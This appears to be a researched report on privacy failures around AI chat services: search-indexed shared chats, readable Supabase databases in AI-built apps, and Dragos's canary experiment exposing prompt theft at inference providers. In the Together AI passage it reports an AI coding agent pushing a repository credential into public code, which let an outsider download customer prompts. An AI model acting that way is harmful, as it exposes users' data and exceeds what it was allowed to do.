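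The material that appeared in Google included clinical trial results with patients' names, employee reviews, and the names and phone numbers of primary school children. Other finds reportedly included the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, which let anyone who has them take the money. Much of the rest was harmless, such as a user's question to Claude about how to become a nine-tailed fox and a document Axios found about changes to a university's calendar.

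Anthropic said the system had worked as intended. In a statement to several reporters, quoted in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026), the company described the links as "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves". It added that it does not give search engines a directory of shared chats. It told Axios that search engines could find a chat only after somebody had posted the link where they could crawl it, for example on social media or a discussion forum.

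Reporters disagreed about whether Anthropic had used noindex. WIRED found no noindex tag in a sample of the exposed pages. On 27 July, Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* found an equivalent instruction in the header that Claude's server sent with a shared page. Both could be right, since someone who inspects only a page's code won't see its header. Anthropic may also have added the header that weekend; Search Engine Journal could not rule this out.

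The answer made little difference for Google while robots.txt still disallowed crawling of shared chats, because Google's crawler could not read a noindex instruction in either place. An archived copy of robots.txt shows that the block was in place by September 2025, the month of the first Claude episode. Anthropic had therefore kept relying on a control that had already failed publicly, even though Google's documentation explains why it fails.

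Anthropic now puts noindex on every shared chat, according to its guide *Public links for shared chats*. This will keep the pages out of Google only if the company has also lifted the block in robots.txt. In the same guide, Anthropic tells users to treat a public link as public. Members of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans can't create public links. They can share chats only with people who sign in, which is a much stronger protection than asking search engines not to list a page. Anthropic doesn't offer this more private kind of sharing on personal plans.

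### The four designs side by side

Chats in all four services stayed private until the user acted. The services differed in what the user had to do next and in how much the screen showed about the consequences.

| Service | What the user saw | Steps to publication | Reported size | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, July 2025 | "Make this chat discoverable", with a line about web searches | Share the chat, then tick an empty box | Nearly 100,000 chats | Withdrew the option and asked search engines to remove the chats |
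| Grok, August 2025 | No warning about publication | Press share | Nearly 300,000 to more than 370,000 chats | No comment |
| Meta AI, June 2025 | "Post to feed", described as public (wording from August) | Open the share box, then choose the feed | Not established | Reportedly limited the feed to posts that staff made or approved |
| Claude, July 2026 | "Anyone with the link can view" | Create a public link; a search engine then has to find it | More than 200 chats in Google, about 612 results in Bing | Said users had chosen to share; now puts noindex on shared chats |

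Search engines listed many fewer shared chats from Claude than from Grok, which fits Anthropic's account of how the links got out. If search engines had been able to collect every shared Claude chat, they would probably have listed far more than a few hundred. Robots.txt may also have reduced the number, although some chats were still listed.

### Did users choose to publish?

OpenAI and Anthropic both pointed out that users had opted in. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was unimpressed, and summarized Anthropic's position as "it's not their problem" in *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google*.

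OpenAI had a seemingly strong argument that users had opted in, because the checkbox was unticked by default and the text below it mentioned web searches. If the checkbox worked as OpenAI described, someone ticked it for each of the nearly 100,000 chats. Willison noted that many commentators could not understand how anyone had been confused.

Willison argued that the label made sense only to users who understood that a page can be open to anyone with its address and still be hard to find, that "web searches" meant Google and not the search box inside ChatGPT, and that a site can choose which of its pages a search engine lists. Many people also tick boxes without reading them, to get to the next screen. Hardly anyone who shares a chat wants it in Google, so a sensible reader might have concluded that the box meant something else. Fast Company's reporting raised another possibility, that people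 thought they had to tick the box before a friend could open the link.

Anthropic's case is weaker for chats than for artifacts. Claude users who shared a chat agreed that anyone with the link could read it, but not that strangers could find the link. *Claude chats and workspaces turn up on Google, revealing avoidable privacy flaw* (Ancell, 2026) reports that developers made this objection at the time and argued that every product with one-click public links should keep them out of search engines unless the user asks for a listing. Others replied that the users had knowingly made the links public. That reply has some force for artifacts, at least, because the warning mentioned search results.

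Direct evidence of accidental exposure comes from very few people. Forbes contacted two Grok users whose chats were in Google, and neither had known the chats were there. In 2025 it also reached a Claude user who denied having posted the link anywhere. That denial and Anthropic's explanation could both be true. Anthropic acknowledges in its guide that a person who receives a link can post it, and the original user might never find out.

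Reporters have mostly inferred from the chats' contents that people published them by accident. Few people would knowingly publish a draft message to an ex-girlfriend, which Cox found among the ChatGPT chats, or an account of their post-traumatic stress, which Fast Company found. This inference is reasonable for any one chat, but it doesn't show how many of the hundreds of thousands were mistakes. Many LinkedIn posts, personal websites and small apps turned up in the same searches, and their owners may have welcomed visitors.

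OpenAI's decision to withdraw the checkbox is probably better evidence. The company had an interest in defending the label, and at first it did, but within days it concluded that the feature made accidental sharing too easy. That concern applies more strongly to Grok, which showed its users no such label.

A user's consent also doesn't cover the other people whose information is in the chat. The patients in the clinical trial and the children on the phone list had not chosen to share anything, even if the users who published their information fully understood the warning.

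Google says site owners decide what is public, and its spokesperson told WIRED that it gives them clear controls over crawling and indexing and always respects them. This was accurate in the Claude case but not very helpful, because Google could respect the robots.txt block by not reading the pages and still list their addresses. Anthropic could have avoided this by following Google's instructions, but Google's system also makes it easy for site owners to request privacy in the wrong way.

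### Why removal is incomplete

Removing a chat from Google's results leaves the page online. After the Claude results disappeared in July 2026, Nolan found that many of the links still worked for anyone who had them. The same was true of the ChatGPT chats that Cox described in August 2025. The user has to turn off the share link to make the page inaccessible. In Claude, an artifact made in a chat has to be unshared separately, so a person who unshares only the conversation may leave the document it produced open to everyone.

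Removing a chat from Google doesn't remove it from other search engines, which have their own indexes. Bing still showed about 612 Claude results when the same search on Google returned nothing. The Claude chats had also appeared in Brave and DuckDuckGo. MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* made the same point about the 2025 episode.

If Ana turns off her link, the result may still appear in Google until the crawler returns, though anyone who clicks on it will no longer reach the conversation. Anthropic suggests using Google's tool for removing outdated content to get the result removed sooner. But Ana would first have to know that her chat was listed, and none of the four companies is reported to have notified the people whose chats turned up.

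Web archives are harder to deal with because they exist to preserve pages that disappear. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves copies of web pages that anyone can read years later. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025), an investigation with the Belgian researcher Nicolas Deleur, found 110,000 complete ChatGPT conversations there after OpenAI had begun removing shared chats from Google's index. In one, a user had asked in Arabic for a story attacking the Egyptian president, and details in the chat could have identified the user.

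According to Digital Digging, using the share button was enough for a chat to be archived. Some archived chats may therefore belong to people who had left OpenAI's checkbox empty, since it applied to search engines, not archives. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reported that a researcher had found chats from several companies' chatbots in the Internet Archive.

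Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told Digital Digging that the archive would probably agree to exclude ChatGPT's shared pages if OpenAI asked, but that OpenAI had not asked. Users who didn't know their chats had been archived could hardly make the request themselves.

Even the company cannot delete copies that other people have saved. The researcher who collected nearly 100,000 ChatGPT chats still had them after OpenAI withdrew the feature, and people saved and circulated many of the Claude chats before the search results disappeared. A page can disappear if nobody copied it before its owner took it down, so the statement by Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute to the BBC that leaked conversations "will stay there forever" does not hold in every case. But the owner cannot reliably find out who read or copied a page that anyone can open without signing in. Someone who shared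 a password or a wallet key should therefore replace it, even if the link no longer works.

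## Large-scale scans: how common open databases are

In September 2026 the security company UpGuard reported finding 16,326 databases on the hosted backend Supabase with tables that strangers could read. It had checked about 300,000 websites, so about 5 percent were open. Other scans published that year gave figures of 21, 71 and 99 percent. The figures differ mostly because each team started with different apps and had its own definition of "open".

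A failure rate from a scan is only as reliable as the list of apps and the test used to produce it, and news reports often leave out both.

### The public key and row-level security

When an app queries a Supabase database directly, each request carries a key that identifies the project. Supabase expects developers to put this key in the app's code, where any visitor can copy it. SecurityLab (2026), a Russian security news site, points out that finding the key there doesn't mean a secret has leaked. A visitor who has only the key gets the database role "anon", for anonymous, while a user who logs in gets "authenticated".

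Supabase runs on Postgres, a widely used database program that controls access to data with two checks. A grant determines whether a role may use a table at all. Row-level security then determines which rows the role can reach. Until 2026, Supabase automatically issued the grants for every new table in the standard "public" area, so row-level security was the only check on what data a visitor could reach.

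A developer could protect a table of chats like this:

```
-- Switch on row-level security
alter table public.chats enable row level security;

-- Signed-in users may read only rows that carry their own ID
create policy "owners read own chats" on public.chats
  for select to authenticated
  using (auth.uid() = user_id);
```

Suppose Ana has chats in this table, and Ben has an account of his own. If both roles have the necessary grants, the outcome depends on the rules:

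| Row-level security | A visitor who hasn't logged in can read | Ben can read |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Everyone's chats | Everyone's chats |
| On, with no policy | Nothing | Nothing |
| On, with a policy that admits any signed-in user | Nothing | Everyone's chats |
| On, with the owner policy above | Nothing | Ben's chats |

A developer who turns on row-level security but forgets to add a policy will probably notice within minutes, because the app shows no chats. If row-level security is off, the app seems to work perfectly, as it does with the weak Firebase rule, because its code requests only the user's own chats.

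AI tools make this easier to miss. Tables created by hand in Supabase's dashboard get row-level security by default, according to SecurityLab, but migrations (scripts that change a database's structure), outside tools and AI agents can bypass that protection. Lovable, a service that builds apps from a written description, creates the database itself. Supabase notes in a customer story that Lovable's users "never ask for a database", so an app's owner may not know it has tables to protect. Owners who do know may still struggle with row-level security, which Supabase (2026) concedes "can be complex for developers new to the pattern".

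### UpGuard's scan of Supabase sites

UpGuard found its sites through BuiltWith, a service that records which software websites use, and the Chrome UX Report, Google's public data on sites that Chrome users visit. This description comes from *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a sales page by Abbi Labs, which offers similar checks. UpGuard's researchers looked for the project's address and public key in each site's code, then requested a table called "users", a common name. If that table didn't exist, the database's response sometimes included the name of another available table.

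In most of the 16,326 databases, the researchers looked at table structures and field names rather than downloading all the data they could reach. From the structures and names, they judged that 9,104 databases, or 56 percent, held personal data. A smaller share had fields that could hold passwords or login tokens, and a few appeared to have fields for card details.

A field called "email" may contain only invented addresses, for example in an abandoned test project, so UpGuard examined several databases more closely. One belonged to a service for creators of adult content and held records on 65,467 users, with dates of birth, details from identity documents and more than 100,000 private messages. Another held over 100,000 text messages from a service for receiving one-time codes, including ordinary correspondence between strangers. The database of a company that helps people move to Canada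 contained 884 passwords in plain text. These cases show that some of the 16,326 exposures were serious, but they don't show how many.

UpGuard may also have missed some open databases. If a developer had protected "users" but left a table called "conversations" open, the test might not have found it. This limits what the test can show about chat logs, which are more likely to be in a table with a name like "conversations".

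*Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the researchers blamed apps designed by AI coding agents. That is plausible given how such agents create tables, but the scan covered Supabase sites in general. The published results don't give separate rates for apps written by people and by AI, so we can't tell from them which fail more often.

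### Lovable apps in 2025 and 2026

An earlier scan looked only at apps made with Lovable. Of 1,645 apps showcased on Lovable, 170 (about 10 percent) let people read or change data without logging in. Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, dates the discovery of this problem to 20 March 2025. The scan's results appear in social media posts collected on *CVE-2025-48757*, a page run by the security company Intruder. The affected apps had 303 open endpoints, which are addresses where an app sends requests for data. The data included names, home addresses, the amounts people owed and secret keys for other services.

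One of those posts gives disabled row-level security as the cause. Palmer's technical note *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) describes a broader problem, in which the rules may exist but don't match what the app is supposed to allow. The flaw is listed under that number in CVE, the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of the entry, gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and notes that Lovable disputes the entry.

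Showcased apps may not be typical, because their makers may have taken more care than usual or built them as demonstrations with no real users. The result is also old. The CVE entry covers Lovable only up to 15 April 2025, and Lovable now checks for missing access rules whenever someone publishes an app. Users must start a more thorough scan manually, and Lovable warns that neither scan guarantees security.

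The Hamburg security firm Crissy Field worked with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt on a far larger study, which appeared in November 2026. The firm took its list of apps from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contained 159,041 Lovable projects from December 2025 to September 2026. The researchers examined the 34,545 that stored data in Supabase (Cornelißen, 2026, *Lovable-Apps*).

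They recorded whether each site sent database records to a visitor who had not logged in, and 24,664 did. On 7,403 of these sites, the records included email addresses, spread over 10,560 tables. The researchers also used the sites' public keys to make further read-only requests. They didn't download whole databases, so their counts cover only what they retrieved, and the exposed collections may be larger.

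Some of the data was clearly not meant to be public, including more than 1,000 records with passport numbers and 280,000 emails that one company had sent to its customers. The researchers also found over 80,000 profiles from a forum and more than 200,000 chat messages. Handelsblatt reported that data thieves could have been exploiting the weakness for at least a year, but that doesn't establish that anyone did.

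### How the definition changes the rate

Crissy Field's counts can produce four quite different percentages, all arithmetically correct:

| Sites counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 24,664 that sent any database records | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | 71% |
| 7,403 that sent email addresses | 24,664 that sent any records | 30% |
| 7,403 that sent email addresses | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | 21% |
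| 7,403 that sent email addresses | 159,041 Lovable projects in the archive | 5% |

The 71 percent figure is the least useful as a measure of leaks. A site normally sends records on a first visit because its own code requested them, often for good reason, such as to show a shop's products or a blog's posts. The figure is probably a better measure of how many apps display something from a database than of how many have a security problem. MovilZona's *Grave problema de seguridad* (2026) nevertheless described all 24,664 as having open databases.

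Dobler (2026), in *Tausende Lovable-Apps legen Nutzerdaten ohne Login offen*, used the 7,403 sites with email addresses instead. This is a better choice, since ordinary users' addresses seldom belong on a page that anyone can open. The count still includes some false alarms, because a site may publish a contact address on purpose or contain test data, and Crissy Field itself warned that the 30 percent is not a confirmed leak rate. The count would also miss a site that exposed passport numbers or private messages but no email addresses.

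The 5 percent figure counts every project without a detected Supabase database as safe. Some of those projects, such as a simple calculator, probably store no personal data. Others may use a backend that Crissy Field didn't test.

The 21 percent figure is the most relevant of the four for someone deciding whether to trust a Lovable app that stores data in Supabase, but it is only a rough guide. Common Crawl collects pages its crawler can find, so it tends to miss apps that people share only with colleagues or friends. Crissy Field says the selection doesn't represent all Lovable apps. The firm also sells security reviews, which gives it an interest in alarming results, but it published the reasons to be cautious about them.

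The 21 percent and UpGuard's 5 percent don't show that Lovable apps are four times as likely to leak data as other Supabase apps, because the tests were too different. UpGuard guessed the name of one table and counted any that it could read, whatever the table contained. Crissy Field started from records that the site was already sending and then looked for email addresses. Finding out whether Lovable apps are worse would require running the same test on both groups.

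The 2025 result isn't comparable either. The rise from 10 percent to 21 percent doesn't show that Lovable's apps became less secure, because the earlier scan covered a showcase and counted apps with data that strangers could read or change. Cornelißen concludes that little has changed overall, based partly on Christopher Helm's check of 670 German websites in May 2026, which found almost half of the Supabase databases open. The three studies show that the fault persists, but not whether it has become more or less common.

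Other scans have an even wider gap between the headline figure and the figure for exposed private data. Symbiotic Security's *We scanned 1,072 vibe coded apps* reports that 98 percent of the apps had at least one security flaw. ("Vibe coding" means building software by describing it to an AI, often without reading the code.) Only 39 apps, under 4 percent, had tables that anyone with the public key could read in full. The company also says that 172 sites let strangers delete records. That count may be too high, since it would be odd for so many more databases to allow deletion than reading. A database can accept a delete request without reporting an error even if its rules protect every row, so a test that looks only at the response would overcount.

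The security firm Claroc examined web apps that people had built and published with xAI's Grok. *Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that 94.7 percent of the 37,571 apps still online opened without a login. Most of them were games, calculators and landing pages, which would be of little use behind a login. About one in ten contained internal or personal data, and Claroc rated about 2 percent as severe or critical. One of those was a briefing from an intensive care unit with a patient's laboratory results.

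Claroc tested whether a page opened, so it didn't check database rules. The cause of the exposure looks more like the share links described earlier. Grok's publishing screen offered "Anyone with the link", "Invited users" and "Only you", and in Claroc's paid account the first option was already selected.

### What Firehound counted

The security lab CovertLabs runs Firehound, a public directory of iPhone apps that expose their users' data. A post quoted by 9to5Mac credits the directory to a researcher called Harrris0n, who is apparently the Harry who warned Codeway about Chat & Ask AI. In January 2026 the directory listed 198 apps, and data was accessible in 196 of them, according to heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps*.

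The 196 apps are 99 percent of the 198 listed, but that share doesn't show how common leaks are among apps in general, because Firehound lists apps that were found to leak. The post quoted by 9to5Mac describes the 198 as apps that the project had identified as leaking information. Volvoikar (2026), in *iOS Apps Have Been Leaking Users' Information. Here's How to Stop It*, likewise calls Firehound a directory of apps that don't store data securely, with 196 confirmed as vulnerable.

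The OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026) says that 196 of 198 "mostly AI-powered" apps leaked sensitive data. Readers could easily take this to mean that almost all AI apps leak such data. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated.

The other published figure, 103 out of 200, appears to come from Harry's scan of 200 iPhone apps for the Firebase fault found at Codeway. This figure is closer to a real rate because it includes 97 apps in which the scan didn't find the fault. Firehound's directory covers apps that expose data in any way, so an app with sound Firebase rules could still be on it. The two sets of apps may also overlap, so adding the figures together could count some apps twice.

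Even the 52 percent is hard to generalize. heise online found the criteria for checking apps for Firehound unclear, and it is no clearer how Harry chose the 200 apps. The post in 9to5Mac refers to hunting "AI slop", which suggests he looked for hastily made AI apps. If so, the result describes those apps and not the App Store as a whole.

Counts for a single app also vary. For Chat & Ask AI, Firehound listed more than 406 million records from over 18 million users, and Volvoikar gives 380 million messages. The more widely reported figures are 300 million messages and more than 25 million users. Database growth between counts can't explain the difference, because Firehound's figures are higher for messages but lower for users. The counts probably used different definitions of a message or a user, or covered different parts of the data.

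### Comparing the scans

The table uses the most relevant result from each scan. The percentages answer different questions, so their order is not a ranking.

| Scan | Apps checked | What counted | Result | Kind of app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry, early 2026 | 200 iPhone apps, selection unclear | Firebase rules too broad | 103 (52%) | Not established; probably many AI apps |
| Firehound, January 2026 | 198 apps in its directory | Accessible user data | 196 (not a failure rate) | Mostly AI apps, including chatbots |
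| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 sites using Supabase | A readable table | 16,326 (5%) | Any |
| UpGuard, same scan | The same sites | A readable table in a database with signs of personal data | 9,104 (3%) | Any |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | Email addresses sent without login | 7,403 (21%) | Built with AI |
| Lovable scan, 2025 | 1,645 showcased apps | Data readable or changeable without login | 170 (10%) | Built with AI |
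| Symbiotic Security | 1,072 apps | Fully readable tables | 39 (4%) | Built with AI |
| Claroc, November 2026 | 37,571 published Grok apps | Severe or critical exposure | About 2% | Built with AI |

### What the rates mean for chat logs

Neither UpGuard's scan nor Crissy Field's measured how often conversations with a chatbot are open to strangers. Lovable's users make shops, forums and booking pages with AI, but most of these apps have no chatbot. The private messages that UpGuard found were on a service for adult creators, and the chat messages that Crissy Field found seem to have been written by people to each other.

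There is currently no good estimate of the share of AI chat apps with open logs. Firehound comes closest, because it concentrates on AI apps and found exposed chat histories among them. It shows that the Codeway case was not unique, but a directory of leaking apps can't give the rate for chatbot apps. The 103 out of 200 isn't a reliable substitute either, because we don't know how the 200 were chosen.

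The scans of other apps are still relevant because a small developer who builds a chatbot on Supabase will probably store its conversations in an ordinary table, protected by the same mechanism as a shop's orders. A scan that looked only for tables of private conversations would also largely avoid the uncertainty behind Crissy Field's 71 percent, because a shop may want strangers to read its table of products, but a private chatbot has almost no reason to let them read its conversations.

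Crissy Field and UpGuard both tested as visitors who hadn't logged in, so they could have missed faults like Codeway's, which let in anyone with an account. The true number of Supabase apps with bad rules is therefore probably higher than the number of readable databases that UpGuard found. Checking for this fault would mean opening accounts on thousands of apps, which would be slow and raise harder legal questions than loading a public page.

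Chat apps can also have flaws that a database scan doesn't cover. Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) describes tests of AI companion and chatbot apps on Google Play. One app contained its developer's OpenAI token and a private key for Google Cloud. Another let any other app on the phone insert scripts into a conversation the user thought was private. Oversecured reported flaws in several popular apps, too few to calculate a rate.

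The rate per app is also a poor measure of the risk per person. Chat & Ask AI would count as one app in any of these scans, yet it exposed more than 25 million users by Harry's count. The largest customer database described from UpGuard's scan belonged to a parking service and covered a little over 100,000 people. If 5 percent of apps are open, the share of users affected could be far lower or higher, depending on how popular those apps are. None of these scans targeted the main apps from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the rates shouldn't be applied to them.

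### Supabase's new default

Supabase's stricter default for new tables now appears to cover existing projects too. Its changelog entry, *Breaking Change* (2026), scheduled that change for 30 October but doesn't confirm that it happened on time. Abbi Labs says the new default has been in force since that date.

The change removes the automatic grant, so an app can't reach a new table until somebody grants it access. If they forget, the app breaks instead of exposing the data.

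A hurried developer can still undo the protection. If an app requests a table that has no grant, the error message includes the exact command to fix it, according to Supabase. A coding agent told to make the app work may well run that command and do nothing else. The grant doesn't turn on row-level security, so the table could end up as open as before. Supabase's notice to customers follows the grant with commands that enable row-level security and restrict users to their own rows, but the developer or agent has to run those as well.

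The new default does not protect the databases UpGuard had already found, because existing tables keep their permissions. A chatbot whose conversation table dates from 2025 will keep storing new chats under the old permissions until the developer changes them. The Security Advisor in Supabase's dashboard can help developers find unprotected tables.

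## Controlled tests: planted secrets and monitored browsers

A scan can find a database that is open to anyone, but it can't show what companies do with a prompt after an app sends it to them. Even Wu and colleagues, who tested routers directly, could not measure what the routers stored. In July 2026, a team at the security company Dragos tried to get around this limit by putting fake secrets into prompts, sending the prompts to widely used AI services and waiting to see whether anyone used the secrets.

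By November the team, led by HD Moore, who created the hacking tool Metasploit, had sent nearly two million prompts. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reported that intruders broke into three inference providers, resellers read customers' prompts, and companies ignored zero-data-retention settings. Unlike the break-ins, which were crimes against the providers, the other two problems needed no intruder, so they reveal more about how companies configure these services.

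### How a canary identifies a leak

According to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), Dragos put each canary, such as a made-up password for one of its own servers, in only one prompt and sent that prompt to a single provider. If somebody later tried the password on the server, it must have come from that prompt. Dragos could then look up the model, router and privacy setting used for that prompt.

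Some canaries give stronger evidence than others:

| Planted secret | How Dragos notices its use | What its use shows |
|---|---|---|
| Key to an empty account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service | Amazon logs the attempt | Somebody took the key from the prompt and tried it |
| Password for a server that Dragos controls | The server records the login attempt | Somebody took the password and tried it |
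| Unique web address | Dragos's server receives a request | A person or a program opened the address, perhaps as a routine security check |

An inference provider has no good reason to log in with a customer's AWS key, so a login attempt is harder to explain innocently than an opened link.

Dragos also tried to map the companies each prompt passed through. Every request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its own address and the time of the fetch. The team also sent slightly broken requests, because each router wraps its own error message around the one it receives from the next company. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that the team traced about 2,000 routes this way, and that several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

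Those unidentified systems limit what a canary can prove. If a provider passes a prompt to an undisclosed subcontractor and the subcontractor leaks it, the canary still points to the provider. A canary is therefore more reliable evidence of the route a secret took than of which company was at fault.

### Break-ins at three providers

The earliest of the three break-ins dates from mid-July, and none of the providers knew it had been broken into until Dragos contacted it. In the largest break-in, attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys.

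Two hundred keys from two million prompts is about one in 10,000, but a user's risk of having a prompt stolen depended on the provider and the time. Customers who used the affected provider during those windows may have had everything they sent stolen, while most other prompts in the experiment went to other services or were sent at other times. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports Dragos's view that the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests along with the bait. That seems right, since attackers who could tell bait from real prompts would presumably have left the bait alone.

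The attackers tested some keys within hours. They looked for stored files and more passwords, tried to switch on AI models at the account holder's expense, and tried to add their own users so they could come back. In all, the planted keys appeared in tens of thousands of requests to AWS. These attackers evidently wanted credentials and computing power. The experiment doesn't show whether they were also interested in ordinary conversations, although they had probably copied many.

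Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos inferred from the pattern of stolen keys that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived at the provider, not deeper in its systems. KBY Technologies pointed out that this would put the theft before the provider applies a retention setting. No provider has publicly confirmed where the copying happened.

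In the other two break-ins, the stolen requests included some that Dragos had flagged for zero data retention. One attacker seems to have had access to two of the providers at once, because secrets sent to both appeared together on one rented server almost immediately.

Dragos did not name the three. Together AI, an American inference provider, has published its own account, *Security event*, of an incident involving some of the prompts customers had submitted in June and July 2026. Faisal (2026) explains in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the company had collected samples of customers' prompts while testing its software and stored them in a private repository. An AI coding agent then put a credential for that repository into public code, and an outsider used it to download the samples.

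The download included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. This suggests a connection with the Dragos experiment, but Dragos hasn't said whether Together AI is one of its three. An outsider took the data without permission, but only after the company's own agent had published the means to do it, so the incident is hard to classify as a break-in.

### Resellers who switched on logging

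Dragos also sent prompts through an open marketplace where people resell access to AI models. The marketplace passes each request to whichever seller offers the lowest price. A seller who turns on request logging, an ordinary feature, can read and keep the customer's prompts. Dragos found sellers logging prompts and using what they read.

The people who used the planted secrets looked like individuals on home internet connections. They opened the planted links and tried passwords by hand. In one case, a person using a Mac on a French home broadband line typed in the passwords from two prompts, trying to get full control of Dragos's test servers.

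Dragos found a router that was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace, so prompts could end up there even if the developer hadn't chosen it. The router's operator later told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped. Until then, a stranger at home could have read users' prompts even if the developer had compared the privacy policies of the router's listed providers.

Here, requests are exposed without theft because the marketplace lets unknown sellers log them and sends the most traffic to the cheapest seller. Dragos didn't name the marketplace or link it to OpenRouter, so the public can't tell how many apps depend on it.

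### A lab that opened the links

The experiment also caught a Chinese AI lab, again unnamed, opening planted links. Between July and October, the lab's systems fetched the links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. Marking requests "no data collection" or zero data retention didn't reduce the fetching, which occurred in about two-thirds of those requests. The same program also fetched links from prompts that Dragos sent to American companies hosting the lab's models.

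A fetched link doesn't mean a person read the prompt. AI companies look for misuse, and a program that checks links for malware would fetch them too. Dragos recorded that large American providers also returned to fetch links.

One incident is harder to attribute to an automatic check. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt, someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, people had opened it on three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have found the rest in a stored copy.

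KBY Technologies took this to mean that someone had stored the full prompt, though a log containing only links would have been enough. The people in the chat may also have been employees looking into Dragos's complaint, which would explain why so many of them opened the link at once. Even then, somebody had kept at least part of the prompt for more than three weeks.

### How OpenRouter and MiniMax responded

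Moore's post appeared on 19 November 2026. Three days later, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers from its service and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is a provider's entry point for a particular model). Some belonged to providers the researchers had flagged, and OpenRouter included others as a precaution, so the total is not a count of endpoints that violated zero-retention commitments.

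OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it had notified all potentially affected customers. Those customers are usually app developers, and it is unclear how many told their own users. OpenRouter didn't name the three providers it removed. They may not be the three that Dragos found to be compromised, because OpenRouter was also responding to evidence that providers had not followed their own data policies.

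OpenRouter now plans to run tests like Dragos's continuously and to check whether providers forward requests to third parties. It will also want "appropriate assurances and validation" before restoring an endpoint's zero-retention status. These measures suggest that it had previously relied heavily on what providers told it.

OpenRouter also emailed users to warn that third parties might have read their prompts to models from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, and the models' answers. According to *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026), the warning was based on a researcher's test links, which had been opened 40 to 130 hours later. A program that checks links while it processes a request wouldn't need to wait that long, so somebody must have stored the links in the meantime.

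anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarizes the explanation MiniMax gave on 24 November. MiniMax said its security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, saved them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. Some of these requests had zero-retention status. MiniMax said it had recorded only web addresses and IP addresses. It also said that, apart from the opened links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

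MiniMax has switched off the monitor on the forwarding routes it has confirmed and deleted the saved web addresses. Deleting them protects customers, because an address can itself be sensitive. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarize a private document may paste in a link that opens the document for anyone who has it. But the deletion also leaves outsiders with less evidence for checking the company's account.

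This behavior resembles what Dragos described at the unnamed Chinese lab, but Dragos has not said that the lab is MiniMax, and other labs could run similar monitors. MiniMax's explanation therefore shouldn't be read as a reply to the Feishu incident.

Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, was more cautious than MiniMax. It told customers who had used three of the models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed and to revoke any keys, passwords or private links they found in their prompts and outputs.

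### What zero data retention covers

McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, calls zero data retention "a promise, not a control". McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, but the description is accurate. When a developer sets the zero-retention flag, nothing technical stops the provider from saving the prompt. The developer has to trust the provider, and any other company that receives the request from it, not to do so.

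The promise also concerns what happens after processing. A model can't answer a prompt that its provider can't read, so an intruder on the machine processing the prompt can normally read it too. On 8 November 2026, an intruder got into the provider NEAR AI's systems through a flaw in the software that runs its models. NEAR AI acknowledges in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including requests in the company's "confidential" mode. It found no indication that the intruder had reached stored conversations from its chat product.

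If a provider keeps its promise of zero retention, an intruder who gets in for one afternoon can copy that afternoon's prompts but will find no archive from previous months. Moore's comment on the stolen zero-retention requests, that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside", is therefore slightly too strong. At Together AI, the intruder could download prompts from June and July only because the company had saved samples of them. Zero retention protects long chats less, since one intercepted request may contain weeks of earlier conversation.

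Developers can easily choose the wrong setting, too. On OpenRouter, turning off training in the account settings avoids providers that train on prompts but not providers that store them. To exclude providers that may store data, a developer has to change `provider.data_collection` from its default, `allow`, to `deny`. A separate setting, `provider.zdr`, restricts requests to zero-retention endpoints. A developer who assumes that "no training" means "no storage" could mistakenly tell users that nobody keeps their chats.

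Dragos recommends choosing the providers behind a router by hand, testing whether a privacy setting changes where requests go, and avoiding reseller marketplaces. For sensitive material, it considers going directly to the company that runs the model the option with the least exposure, although that company can still have a breach. The only way to keep prompts off other people's servers is to run a model on one's own machine. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list for this costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks most teams should self-host only for their most sensitive work.

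### How a page title reaches an advertising company

Dragos followed prompts after they left the app. Tracker studies instead examine the user's browser, where advertising and analytics code runs on the same page as the chat. Researchers can record everything the browser sends and search it for the words of a test prompt. They need no bait because they can see the data leave.

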